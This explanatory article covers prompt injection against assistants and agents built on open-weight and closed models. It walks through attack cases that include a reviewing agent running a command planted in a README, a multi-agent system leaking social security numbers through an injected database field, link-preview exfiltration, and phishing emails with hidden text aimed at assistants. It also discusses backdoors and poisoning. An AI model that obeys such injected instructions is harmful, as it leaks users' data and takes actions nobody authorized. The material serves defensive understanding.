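# Security risks of open-weight language models and prompt injection through connected data sources

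## Open-weight models and what it means to connect them to outside data

A language model is a program that continues text. It does this using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, inspect and alter it. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps its weights private, and everyone else uses it through a service.

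Companies now connect models of both kinds to email, documents, websites and other software. Connected models therefore process text written by strangers. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page that change what the model outputs or does, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The damage depends partly on the model and partly on what the surrounding program lets it access.

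Open-weight models are a serious choice for this kind of work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of traffic through a gateway run by the cloud company Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. A rise of that size is hard to dismiss, but it covers only one vendor's customers, so it is poor evidence about the market as a whole.

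### Degrees of openness

"Open" can refer to several parts of a model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects security, distinguishes three that a developer can publish or withhold separately. Open weights are the trained parameters. Open data is the material from every stage of training, or at least a large portion of it; a list of web addresses is enough if it identifies the data precisely. An open pipeline is the code and documentation for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and serving the model. Zingg and colleagues call a model with all three fully transparent. The table uses their October 2026 classification.

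| What the developer publishes | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| None of the three | Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) |
| Weights, data and pipeline | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

They found no notable developer that publishes its data or pipeline while withholding the weights. Developers continue to release weights at a fast pace. At the end of October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter successor model, Large 4 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Three weeks later, Tencent released the weights of its flagship model, Hy4 (TechNode, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token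 context*, 2026).

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. These let a user see the probability that the model assigns to every possible next piece of text. The user of a closed model sees only the output of a hidden procedure, which may include several models, or filters before and after the model. A test of a closed model is therefore often a test of a whole system, and comparing it with a test of an open-weight model run on its own can be misleading.

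"Open source" is a stricter and more disputed label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, requires developers of an open-source AI system to release its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold the data itself. Zingg and colleagues consider this too loose, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the rule as contested. Few well-known models satisfy it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required information about training data. By their own criteria, Zingg and colleagues list thirteen models or model families as fully transparent, but they note that the developers of several withhold part of the data.

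Licences also differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models and releases the code for running them but not for training them, so most people in the field would not call them open source. These distinctions matter less for the security of a working assistant than whether the weights are public. Published training data gives users only limited assurance because, as Zingg and colleagues argue, outsiders have no practical way to check that a given set of weights came from it.

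### How a connected assistant answers a request

Take a joinery firm with fifteen employees. It has downloaded an open-weight model and built an assistant around it, which can search the firm's shared inbox, its company documents and the web, and can send mail. An employee asks the assistant whether the timber merchant has confirmed Thursday's delivery and, if so, to let the customer know. What happens next goes roughly like this:

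1. The program around the model assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives at one moment. The operator's instructions come first. In them the firm describes the assistant's job and the tools available to it.
2. The program adds the employee's request.
3. The model produces text. It has no way to open the inbox itself, so it writes out a call in an agreed format, naming the search tool and the words to look for. The program runs the search.
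4. The program adds whatever the search returned, say three emails from timber merchants, to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. It produces an answer for the employee or another tool call, in this case one that sends a message to the customer. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

The employee typed one sentence and reads the answer, but may never see the three emails that shaped it. The model receives those emails as text in the same context as the firm's own instructions, not through a separate channel. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that programs typically put tool outputs into the context without marking how far the model should trust them. The context can also be very long. Hy4 accepts a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for thousands of ordinary emails.

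Several terms describe variations on this loop. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context before the model answers. In the simplest version, the model does not help decide what to look up. A tool is any function that the model can call through the surrounding program, from a web search to a payment. An agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions through tools over several steps. The joinery's assistant is a simple agent. Chu stresses that each tool call affects the world and that some of these effects are irreversible.

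An agent's memory is the information it keeps for later use. Some of it lasts only as long as the current conversation, but many agents also save notes to a permanent store and load them into later contexts. A sentence from an email in March can therefore be in the model's input in June.

Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of assistant and data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with a common format. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 and about a year later gave it to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). The application that contains the model is called the host. Components inside the host, called clients, exchange messages with servers, which are programs that offer data, ready-made prompts or tools.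 The joinery might use one server for its mail and another for its documents.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the figure is not a count of users, but it does indicate that the standard is widely used.

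The Model Context Protocol defines how messages travel but cannot make them trustworthy, as its specification acknowledges. The specification requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before they invoke a tool or pass the user's data to a server, but the protocol cannot enforce this rule, so developers have to build it into their own applications. The specification also warns developers to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. That warning is easy to overlook because a description looks like documentation, although the model receives it as more text in the context.

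### Which inputs outsiders can write

For the joinery, the useful exercise is to go through everything that enters the context and ask who could have written it.

| Input | Who writes it | Can an outsider write it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's instructions | The firm | No |
| Employee's request | An employee | No, unless the employee pastes in outside text |
| Shared inbox | Anyone who has the address | Yes |
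| Company documents | Staff, but also suppliers and customers whose files staff have saved | In part |
| Web pages and search results | Whoever publishes the page | Yes |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Yes, if the firm uses another company's server |
| Memory | The assistant, from material it processed earlier | Indirectly |

The inbox and the web obviously contain text from outsiders. Company documents do too, although the firm thinks of them as its own. A joinery's files are full of quotations, drawings and contracts that other people sent. Once an employee saves a supplier's PDF to the shared folder, a search returns it alongside the firm's own price list.

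Chu describes the intended order of authority as developer first, then operator, then user, with the environment last. The environment is everything that tools return, so it includes most of the rows that outsiders can write. Chu says most agents break this order by treating text from the environment as if it had authority. The joinery's assistant can read private correspondence and send mail, so this mistake could do the firm more harm than a wrong answer would.

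### Who the attackers are and whom they harm

Zingg and colleagues distinguish four adversaries by the access each has to the model.

The most ordinary attacker plays no part in building the model and can only give it input once it is running. Anyone who emails the joinery is in this position. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that automated shopping agents buy a more expensive product.

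An outside poisoner has no access to the developer's systems either, but tries to corrupt the model itself. The poisoner can post poisoned text on sites from which developers collect training data, without knowing whether or when anyone will collect it. The poisoner can also alter the weights of a popular model and pass the altered copy off as the original. The joinery could download such a copy by mistake, because the largest hosting site, Hugging Face, carries more than three million models by Gillin's account, and a convincing imitation could be among them.

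A malicious insider works for the organisation that develops the model. This might be an engineer who slips in training data that makes the model more likely to write insecure code, and who has to get it past code review, data audits and tests before release. The developer itself may also be the adversary, and could for instance release an agent that covertly sends its users' data back to the company. The poisoner, the insider and the dishonest developer all act on the model before the joinery starts using it. They often aim to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A stranger with an email account can attempt an attack at any time after the joinery starts using the model, and can keep trying.

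This scheme is about models, and it leaves out some of the people around a connected assistant. A company that runs a tool server for the joinery supplies no weights, yet it has a more privileged position than someone who writes a random web page. Chu's wider list of actors includes suppliers who tamper with software packages or tool servers, other agents that exchange messages with the assistant, and the operator. The longer list is a better checklist for a firm deciding what to connect, while the four adversaries are more useful for asking what open weights change.

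Adversaries who only supply input fall into two groups. The first group is users who jailbreak a model, getting it to produce output that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. They misuse the model, and any victims are people elsewhere who may never have used it. The second group plants instructions in data that someone else's model will process, in order to attack the people who rely on that model. At the joinery, those people are the employee at the keyboard and the customers whose letters are in the inbox.

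The two cases create different incentives. Zingg and colleagues observe that a flaw in ordinary software usually hurts whoever runs the program, so that person has a reason to install the repair. Someone who misuses a model has no such reason and will keep the flawed copy. The joinery, like most software users, would install a more resistant model immediately if one existed, although repairing a language model is much harder than repairing a program.

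Much of the argument over open weights concerns misuse. Bengio and colleagues worry chiefly about malicious actors who download a model and train it further to remove its refusals. That worry is well founded, but it does not apply directly to the joinery. A stranger who writes to the shared inbox wants the assistant to forward a customer's bank details, and gains nothing from a model that will explain how to build a weapon. The assistant can already forward mail. The stranger cannot retrain the copy on the firm's machine, and can only get it to forward the details through the text of an email.

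## What prompt injection is and why it works

The stranger who writes to the joinery exploits a weakness that people first noticed in much simpler software. In September 2022, Riley Goodside demonstrated it on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that developers were building into their own products. He asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to drop the translation and output a phrase he had chosen. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after he added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks.

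A day later the software developer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He pointed out that companies were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever their customers typed, so any customer could try to replace the company's instructions. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". A Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month, but Willison's post made the name common.

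In all of these examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could also be someone who never uses the system. They placed instructions in material that another person's assistant would later retrieve, and the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They called this indirect prompt injection, and compared giving a model untrusted text to running a program sent by a stranger.

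### Definitions and neighbouring attacks

Prompt injection is an attack in which text acts as an instruction to a language model even though its author had no authority to give it. In the direct form, the attacker enters the text as the system's user. In the indirect form, the text comes from a connected source and steers a model that is serving someone else. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that this person can be an innocent victim, unaware that the prompt contains a third party's text. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines agent hijacking as indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

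Several other attacks resemble prompt injection, and writers often mix them up.

| Attack | Who attacks | Who suffers | When | Through what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who can write to a connected source | The user or the operator | While the model is in use | Retrieved text |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator | While the model is in use | The user's own input |
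| Jailbreak | The user | Often people elsewhere | While the model is in use | The user's own input |
| Training-data poisoning | Anyone who can get text into the training data | Later users | During training | Training data |
| Backdoor | Anyone who can alter the model, including its developer | Later users | Planted before use, active when the trigger appears | Weights or packaging |
| SQL injection | Anyone who can submit text to a program | The database's owner and the people whose data it holds | While the program is in use | Text that the program pastes into a database command |

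Direct prompt injection and jailbreaks are the hardest pair to separate, because the same person can attempt both. They differ in whose rules the attacker breaks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker overrides the operator, for example by getting a shop's chatbot to reveal the shop's private instructions. A jailbreak overcomes the refusals that the developer trained into the model, so a customer who gets the same chatbot to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken it. Attackers also combine injection with jailbreaking. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injected instructions they collected from the web.

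Poisoning is a way of attacking a model, and a backdoor is one possible result. The terminology can be confusing, because the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls attacks at training time "virtual" prompt injection. In practice, prompt injection and backdoors need very different fixes. The joinery can end an injection attack by deleting the malicious email before the assistant has copied anything from it into memory. Deleting emails doesn't remove a backdoor, so the firm would have to replace the model's weights. Greshake and colleagues noted that indirect injection is conceptually similar to a backdoor but takes less skill and money, and requires almost no control over the model or knowledge of it.

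### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who types the right characters can end the intended command and begin another, which the database then executes. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the placeholder, so the visitor's text is treated as data whatever it contains.

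In 2022, Willison wanted language models to have one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with both fields, but attacks through the data field still worked. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted to knowing how to prevent SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison thought separating the two fields would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture models used at the time.

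The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns developers against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads developers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, and engineers can enforce that difference, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges for that party's benefit. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

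Similar vulnerabilities took years to address. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected themselves, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run input data as program code. Engineers needed about three decades of partial repairs to contain buffer overflows, including hardware that marks areas of memory as data and refuses to execute them. Ordinary language models have no equivalent marking for data.

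### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its whole context, including its own earlier output, as one string, even though a chat window displays it as separate messages. The chat program inserts short labels, called role markers, to show where the operator's text, the user's text or a tool's output begins and ends.

These markers began as a way to get models to reply, not as a security system. Early users found that a model given a question might continue with another question, so they labelled the parts of the prompt by speaker, as in a play script. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers turned the labels into formal markers, added new ones as engineering needs arose, and gradually came to depend on them to indicate how far a model should trust each piece of text.

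A marker can influence the model's output, but it cannot block anything. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same list whether the joinery's owner or a stranger wrote it. The model then uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all the earlier positions, including the marker's, and compute the next token. The marker affects that computation only because the model learned during training which kinds of output usually follow it.

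Training also explains why the effect is weak. Developers reward models for carrying out requests and teach them to treat a tool's output as information. In ordinary training examples, however, the marker and the style of the text agree, since the user's turn contains requests that sound like requests and the tool's turn contains data. A model can do well by responding to the style and mostly ignoring the marker. In an injected email, the two cues conflict because the text is marked as tool output but sounds like a user. Developers can't simply penalize a model for following anything it finds in retrieved text, since users often want it to follow a recipe or installation steps.

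Ye and colleagues tested whether role markers determine how a model processes text. They placed identical passages of web text inside five different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and put it inside the marker for tool output. If markers governed the model's processing, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output. Instead, it gave the user's role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and never gave tool output more than 20%. In a separate trial of 1,000 hijacking attempts, the success rate rose with the probability given to the user's role, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

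A related effect appeared in long operator instructions. The further a sentence was from the start, the less the model's internal activity resembled its response to operator text, and inserting extra operator markers did not change this. This is good evidence that role markers are soft cues, but it comes from four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is less certain that the largest closed models work the same way.

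### The authority test

Injected text can be visible, polite and true, and some of it is hard to tell from ordinary content. Four cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

Suppose a web page wrongly states that the timber merchant has closed down, and the assistant repeats this to an employee. The page is misinformation and not prompt injection, even if it does as much damage, because it doesn't instruct the assistant to do anything. Khodayari and colleagues applied the same distinction when they searched 1.2 billion web addresses. They asked whether a passage functions as an instruction to a model or instead describes, quotes or explains something. Their search for typical phrases across three data sources produced 31,206 matches, of which they confirmed 15,387. Many of the others were harmless text about prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles. The difference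 can be slight. The researchers found one group of pages whose owner presents them as the authoritative source on a subject, which is only a claim, but also tells models to trust no other source, which is an instruction.

Next, suppose an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the merchant needs to confirm Thursday's delivery. The merchant's email asks for the yard's opening hours, and the assistant sends them. The assistant has followed an instruction in an email, but the employee had authorized the merchant to give instructions for that purpose. If the same email asked for the customer list, sending it would go beyond what the employee delegated. The case is less clear if the employee asked only for a summary, but the assistant sent the opening hours anyway and the employee was pleased. It would be odd to call the merchant an attacker, but the assistant still followed an instruction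 from someone who had no right to give one, and a hostile email would have worked in the same way.

Software projects usually come with a README, a file that introduces the project and often lists the commands for installing it. A coding agent asked to install the project is meant to run those commands, but one asked to review it should treat the file only as material to examine. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor reported in March 2026. A user asked an agent made by the data company Snowflake to review a project, and the agent executed a command planted at the end of the README, even though the user had given the file's author no authority to direct the agent.

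Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks each action. Its default rules treat the project in which the agent starts as trusted and code from elsewhere as untrusted. This is a sensible approximation, but a trusted project can contain text that outsiders wrote. Willison also describes a third-party package whose ordinary-looking setup steps fetch a malicious program, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. If the user told the agent to follow those steps, the package's author had authority to direct the agent and abused it, which makes the case closer to a tampered product than to prompt injection.

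The last case is a product page that asks shopping agents to prefer the product. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who control only the text about their own product. The seller in their experiments changes no facts and gains no access to private data, and the customer still makes the final choice. When language models played the customers, text that asks agents to prefer the product considerably increased the share who chose it. Even if the product is suitable, the text is prompt injection because, as Wang and colleagues argue, permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the user's agent. An advertisement that calls a floor the most durable on the market is not prompt injection, since it makes a claim that the agent can weigh against others.

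An instruction is legitimate if whoever wrote it had authority to direct the system in that particular matter, either by position or by delegation from someone with authority. Chu's order of developer, operator, user and environment gives the default, and a user can change it for one task. The same sentence can therefore be a legitimate instruction in one task and an injection in another. A filter that examines only the email often cannot distinguish the two, because the email does not show what the employee delegated.

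### Why no complete fix exists inside the model

Specialists largely agree that the problem will persist. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of prompt injection attacks, describes a broad consensus that it is "not solvable, only containable". Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, a body that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls it an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Consensus is not proof, however. Pant and colleagues tried to supply one for systems built like the joinery's assistant. Their argument has four premises:

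1. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same computation. Nothing in the architecture forces the model to keep them apart, because position shows only where a token stands, and an attacker can copy markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. The model cannot always recover the source of a piece of text from its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for any detector is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5% of the time.
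3. Untrusted text has to influence the output. An assistant that gave no weight to the merchant's email could not report what the merchant wrote.
4. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of examples, while an attacker can express the same content in an unlimited number of ways, through paraphrase, translation or unusual spelling.

Pant and colleagues conclude from these premises that no defence working only inside the shared computation can guarantee that the model will make the right decisions about tools, refusals and memory for every input.

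The premises about shared computation and necessary influence are hard to dispute because they describe how these systems work. The premise about recovering the source is weaker. It is obviously true for single tokens, since "please" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. The researchers assume some overlap in the later stages of processing, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings. They support this with measurements on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the distance between the two kinds of text grew in the early layers and then shrank. But two groups of points can be close together without overlapping. The researchers also compared operators' prompts with users' chat messages, which differ in content as well as in source. The overlap is plausible, and the classifier results of Ye and colleagues also suggest it, but nobody has proved it.

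The formal property behind the conclusion is also narrower than prompt injection. It requires that, under the same trusted instructions, the model makes the same control decision for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning. A model that obeyed every emailed order, however it was worded, would satisfy this property but have no protection against prompt injection. The theorem shows that developers cannot guarantee this consistency through training alone. It does not show that every model can be attacked successfully, or how often attacks succeed.

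Another proof concerns programs that clean up a prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, treat prompts as points in a connected space, meaning a space in one piece. Each prompt *x* has a danger score *f*(*x*) that varies smoothly, and it counts as safe if the score is below a threshold *τ*. The defence is a function *D* that rewrites prompts. They proved that *D* cannot have all three of the following properties:

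- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, which means that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt scores below *τ*.

The core of the proof uses a sequence of safe prompts whose scores rise towards the threshold *τ*. *D* leaves each of these prompts unchanged and is continuous, so it must also leave unchanged the prompt they converge to. That prompt scores exactly *τ*, so it is not safe, but *D* lets it through.

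Bhatt and colleagues prove that no perfect cleaning program can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also give similar prompts similar rewrites. They checked the theory with the proof assistant Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but its practical reach is limited. A prompt exactly on the threshold is borderline and may do no harm, and the result extends to clearly unsafe prompts only if the danger score rises steeply enough near the threshold. The theorem also does not cover filters that simply reject suspicious prompts, better training, changes to the architecture, checks on the output or human review.

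### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers reduce the risk considerably by training models to put the operator's instructions above the user's and not to follow instructions in retrieved text. Willison, a sceptic for four years, accepts that such training appears to have made attacks on the leading models much harder. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, although auto mode was also checking the models' actions, so the result does not reflect training alone. Willison would still not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because failed attempts do not rule out a cleverer attacker. CAISI's findings support his caution, since a model that resisted known attacks gave way far more often to attacks that evaluators had written for it.

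Ye and colleagues think that current training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks, and does less to teach them to recognise where text came from. This also affects legitimate users, because a model that has learned to treat all requests to upload files as suspicious will sometimes refuse an employee who wants to upload one.

Some researchers change the architecture instead. A method called ASIDE gives instruction tokens and data tokens different embeddings from the first layer on, so an attacker cannot fake the difference by typing a marker. Pant and colleagues regard this as the kind of separation their theorem calls for, which seems too generous. Even when the embeddings establish where text came from, the model still has to learn to act on that information, and the data still has to influence the answer. For example, a README labelled as data may contain exactly the steps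 the user wants the agent to follow.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Another reply is to restrict what the surrounding program will do instead of relying on the model's judgement. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude such designs from their theorem. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's, a principle that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this principle, once the joinery's assistant had opened an email from a stranger, the program would refuse to let it search the customer files or send mail. Because an ordinary program enforces it, the rule holds whatever text the model produces.

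These limits reduce the harm but leave the model as easy to steer as before. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT restricts the outgoing network requests that an attacker could use to collect private data, but OpenAI states that injected instructions can still appear in the content ChatGPT processes and affect its behaviour or accuracy. *SoK* similarly concludes that the strongest designs of this type control the actions a system takes and where its data can go, but do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data. For systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

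At the joinery, a strict rule on outgoing mail would stop the stranger from obtaining a customer's bank details, but the stranger's email could still make the assistant tell an employee that the delivery had moved to Friday.

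## How injected instructions arrive through connected data and what they cause

The joinery's assistant finds the stranger's email because it searches the inbox, and attackers can use every other connected source in a similar way. How dangerous a source is depends largely on who can write to it and when its text enters the context. Sometimes text enters when an employee asks about a particular document, but it can also enter without anyone asking for it.

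### Web pages and link previews

A website's owner writes most of its text, but visitors may be able to add comments, job advertisements or listings of goods for sale. All of this text can enter the assistant's context when it opens the page.

The surrounding program converts each page into a format the model can process, and the format affects the risk. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injected instructions from live websites and had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats. When the program had stripped a page to plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs. The rate was 1.1% when the page kept its HTML markup and 0.2% when the model received the server's raw response. The researchers think markup helps because it contains signs that a passage is hidden from human visitors. Errors account for part of the drop, because the longer formats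 overflowed some models' contexts, and a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs failed. The fourth format, a structured snapshot of the displayed page, is a fairer comparison with plain text because it caused few errors. Its rate was also 1.1%.

Some assistants fetch a page as soon as its address appears in a conversation, to show a preview with the title and a short description. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use this text, which the user neither requests nor sees. They built an agent on a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, placed a secret in its context and asked it to summarise a malicious page. In 480 runs, the agent sent the secret to the researchers' server about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, a check on the agent's final answer found nothing wrong, because the answer was an ordinary summary.

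The 89% figure is a poor guide to commercial products because the model was small, the operator's instructions covered little beyond the format of tool calls, and the secret was already in the context. The harmless-looking answers matter more because an agent's outgoing requests are separate from its final answer, so an employee who checks only the answer cannot tell whether the agent has leaked anything.

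### Email, calendars and documents

Anyone who knows the joinery's address can write to its inbox. Outsiders can also send calendar invitations, which Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists alongside emails and documents as carriers of hidden instructions. The text enters the assistant's context when it searches or summarises these sources. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may work without any direct input from the user.

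In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that targeted both recipients and their AI assistants. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, each message combined a password-protected attachment for the recipient with hidden text for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the message, the hidden text could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. The sample Barracuda analysed came from a public-sector domain and listed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation.

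Injected instructions can stay inactive much longer in documents than in emails. An instruction in a supplier's PDF has no effect until a search returns the passage containing it, perhaps months after an employee saved the file. Business databases have the same problem if outsiders can add records. In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security demonstrated this on Salesforce's Agentforce, an assistant for sales staff. According to Willison, they entered instructions in a web form that potential customers use to contact a company, and the form's contents went into the company's database as a sales lead. When an employee asked the assistant about that lead, it leaked the email addresses of other leads.

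### Code repositories and tools

A repository's maintainers control what goes into it, but maintainers of public projects often accept files from strangers. Coding agents process many of these files while they work. Some projects also include a file named AGENTS.md, which contains directions specifically for coding agents. An agent has good reason to follow these directions because they are written for it and, as with README files, the user usually wants them followed. In October 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents would run malware because of what they found in such a file.

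Outsiders can add text to a model's context through a tool's description and its replies. The tool's supplier writes the description, which typically enters the context before the employee's request. The replies arrive later and may contain text from the supplier or from anyone whose data the tool returns. For example, a mail tool from an honest company can still return emails from dishonest people. The supplier may also be dishonest. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

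Researchers have found weaknesses of this type in most well-known coding agents. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger set out to publish one vulnerability a day. By the middle of the month, his reports covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, the open-source agent OpenHands, Anthropic's tools for the Model Context Protocol and several others, as Willison recounts in *The Summer of Johann* (2025).

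An injected instruction seems to be more dangerous when it arrives early in a task. Agents normally keep every tool reply in the context, so the model processes the instruction again at each later step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. In tasks that took four steps, attacks succeeded 61% of the time if the agent met the instruction in the first step, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. Some of this decline may come from the method, because the groups probably contain different tasks, and an agent that obeyed an instruction in its last step would usually have needed another step to carry it out. Even so, repeated exposure is a plausible reason for the large gap between the first and second steps.

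### Memory and messages between agents

Outsiders usually cannot write to an assistant's memory directly, so they must get the assistant to save a note. If a stranger's email gets it to save a false statement about how the joinery handles refunds, that statement will look like the assistant's own knowledge in later conversations. In July 2026, research teams published four attacks on agents within about ten days, including memory poisoning (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

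Larger systems divide work among several agents, and one agent's output then becomes another's input. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, studied a common arrangement in which a central agent, the orchestrator, delegates tasks to specialists. One specialist queried a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private table containing social security numbers, and only requests from privileged users could reach the private table. The researchers played an attacker who could write to the public table but had no access to the private one. The attack proceeded as follows:

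1. The attacker puts an instruction into the public table, in a field meant for the name of a department.
2. A privileged colleague asks a routine question, such as which department Mark works in.
3. The database agent retrieves the injected text along with the answer. It then uses the colleague's privileges to fetch the social security numbers.
4. The database agent passes the numbers to the orchestrator, with a request to forward them.
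5. The orchestrator has the mail agent send them to the attacker.

The access controls worked as designed, because every query to the private table came from someone entitled to make it. Four of the five models leaked the numbers in at least one variant of the attack, and only Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Naik and colleagues tried twenty variants and ran each model 3,000 times, so even a model that rarely leaked could be counted among the four. Developers have released much stronger models since, and the study is better evidence about the arrangement than about how often a current model would fail. It shows that restricting each user's access is not enough if an agent working for a privileged user also processes text from an unprivileged one.

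### From altered words to altered actions

The mildest effect is a false or slanted answer, though even this can be expensive. Barracuda described an invoice email whose hidden text made the assistant add an invented priority task to its summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. If this happened at the joinery, an employee rather than the assistant would make the payment, using an account number from a source the firm trusts.

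Other injected instructions make models leave out information. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a spa's website with hidden text that directed models to write only favourable reviews and omit criticism. Omissions are hard to notice because an employee can check a surprising claim but has no obvious reason to look for a complaint that a summary does not mention.

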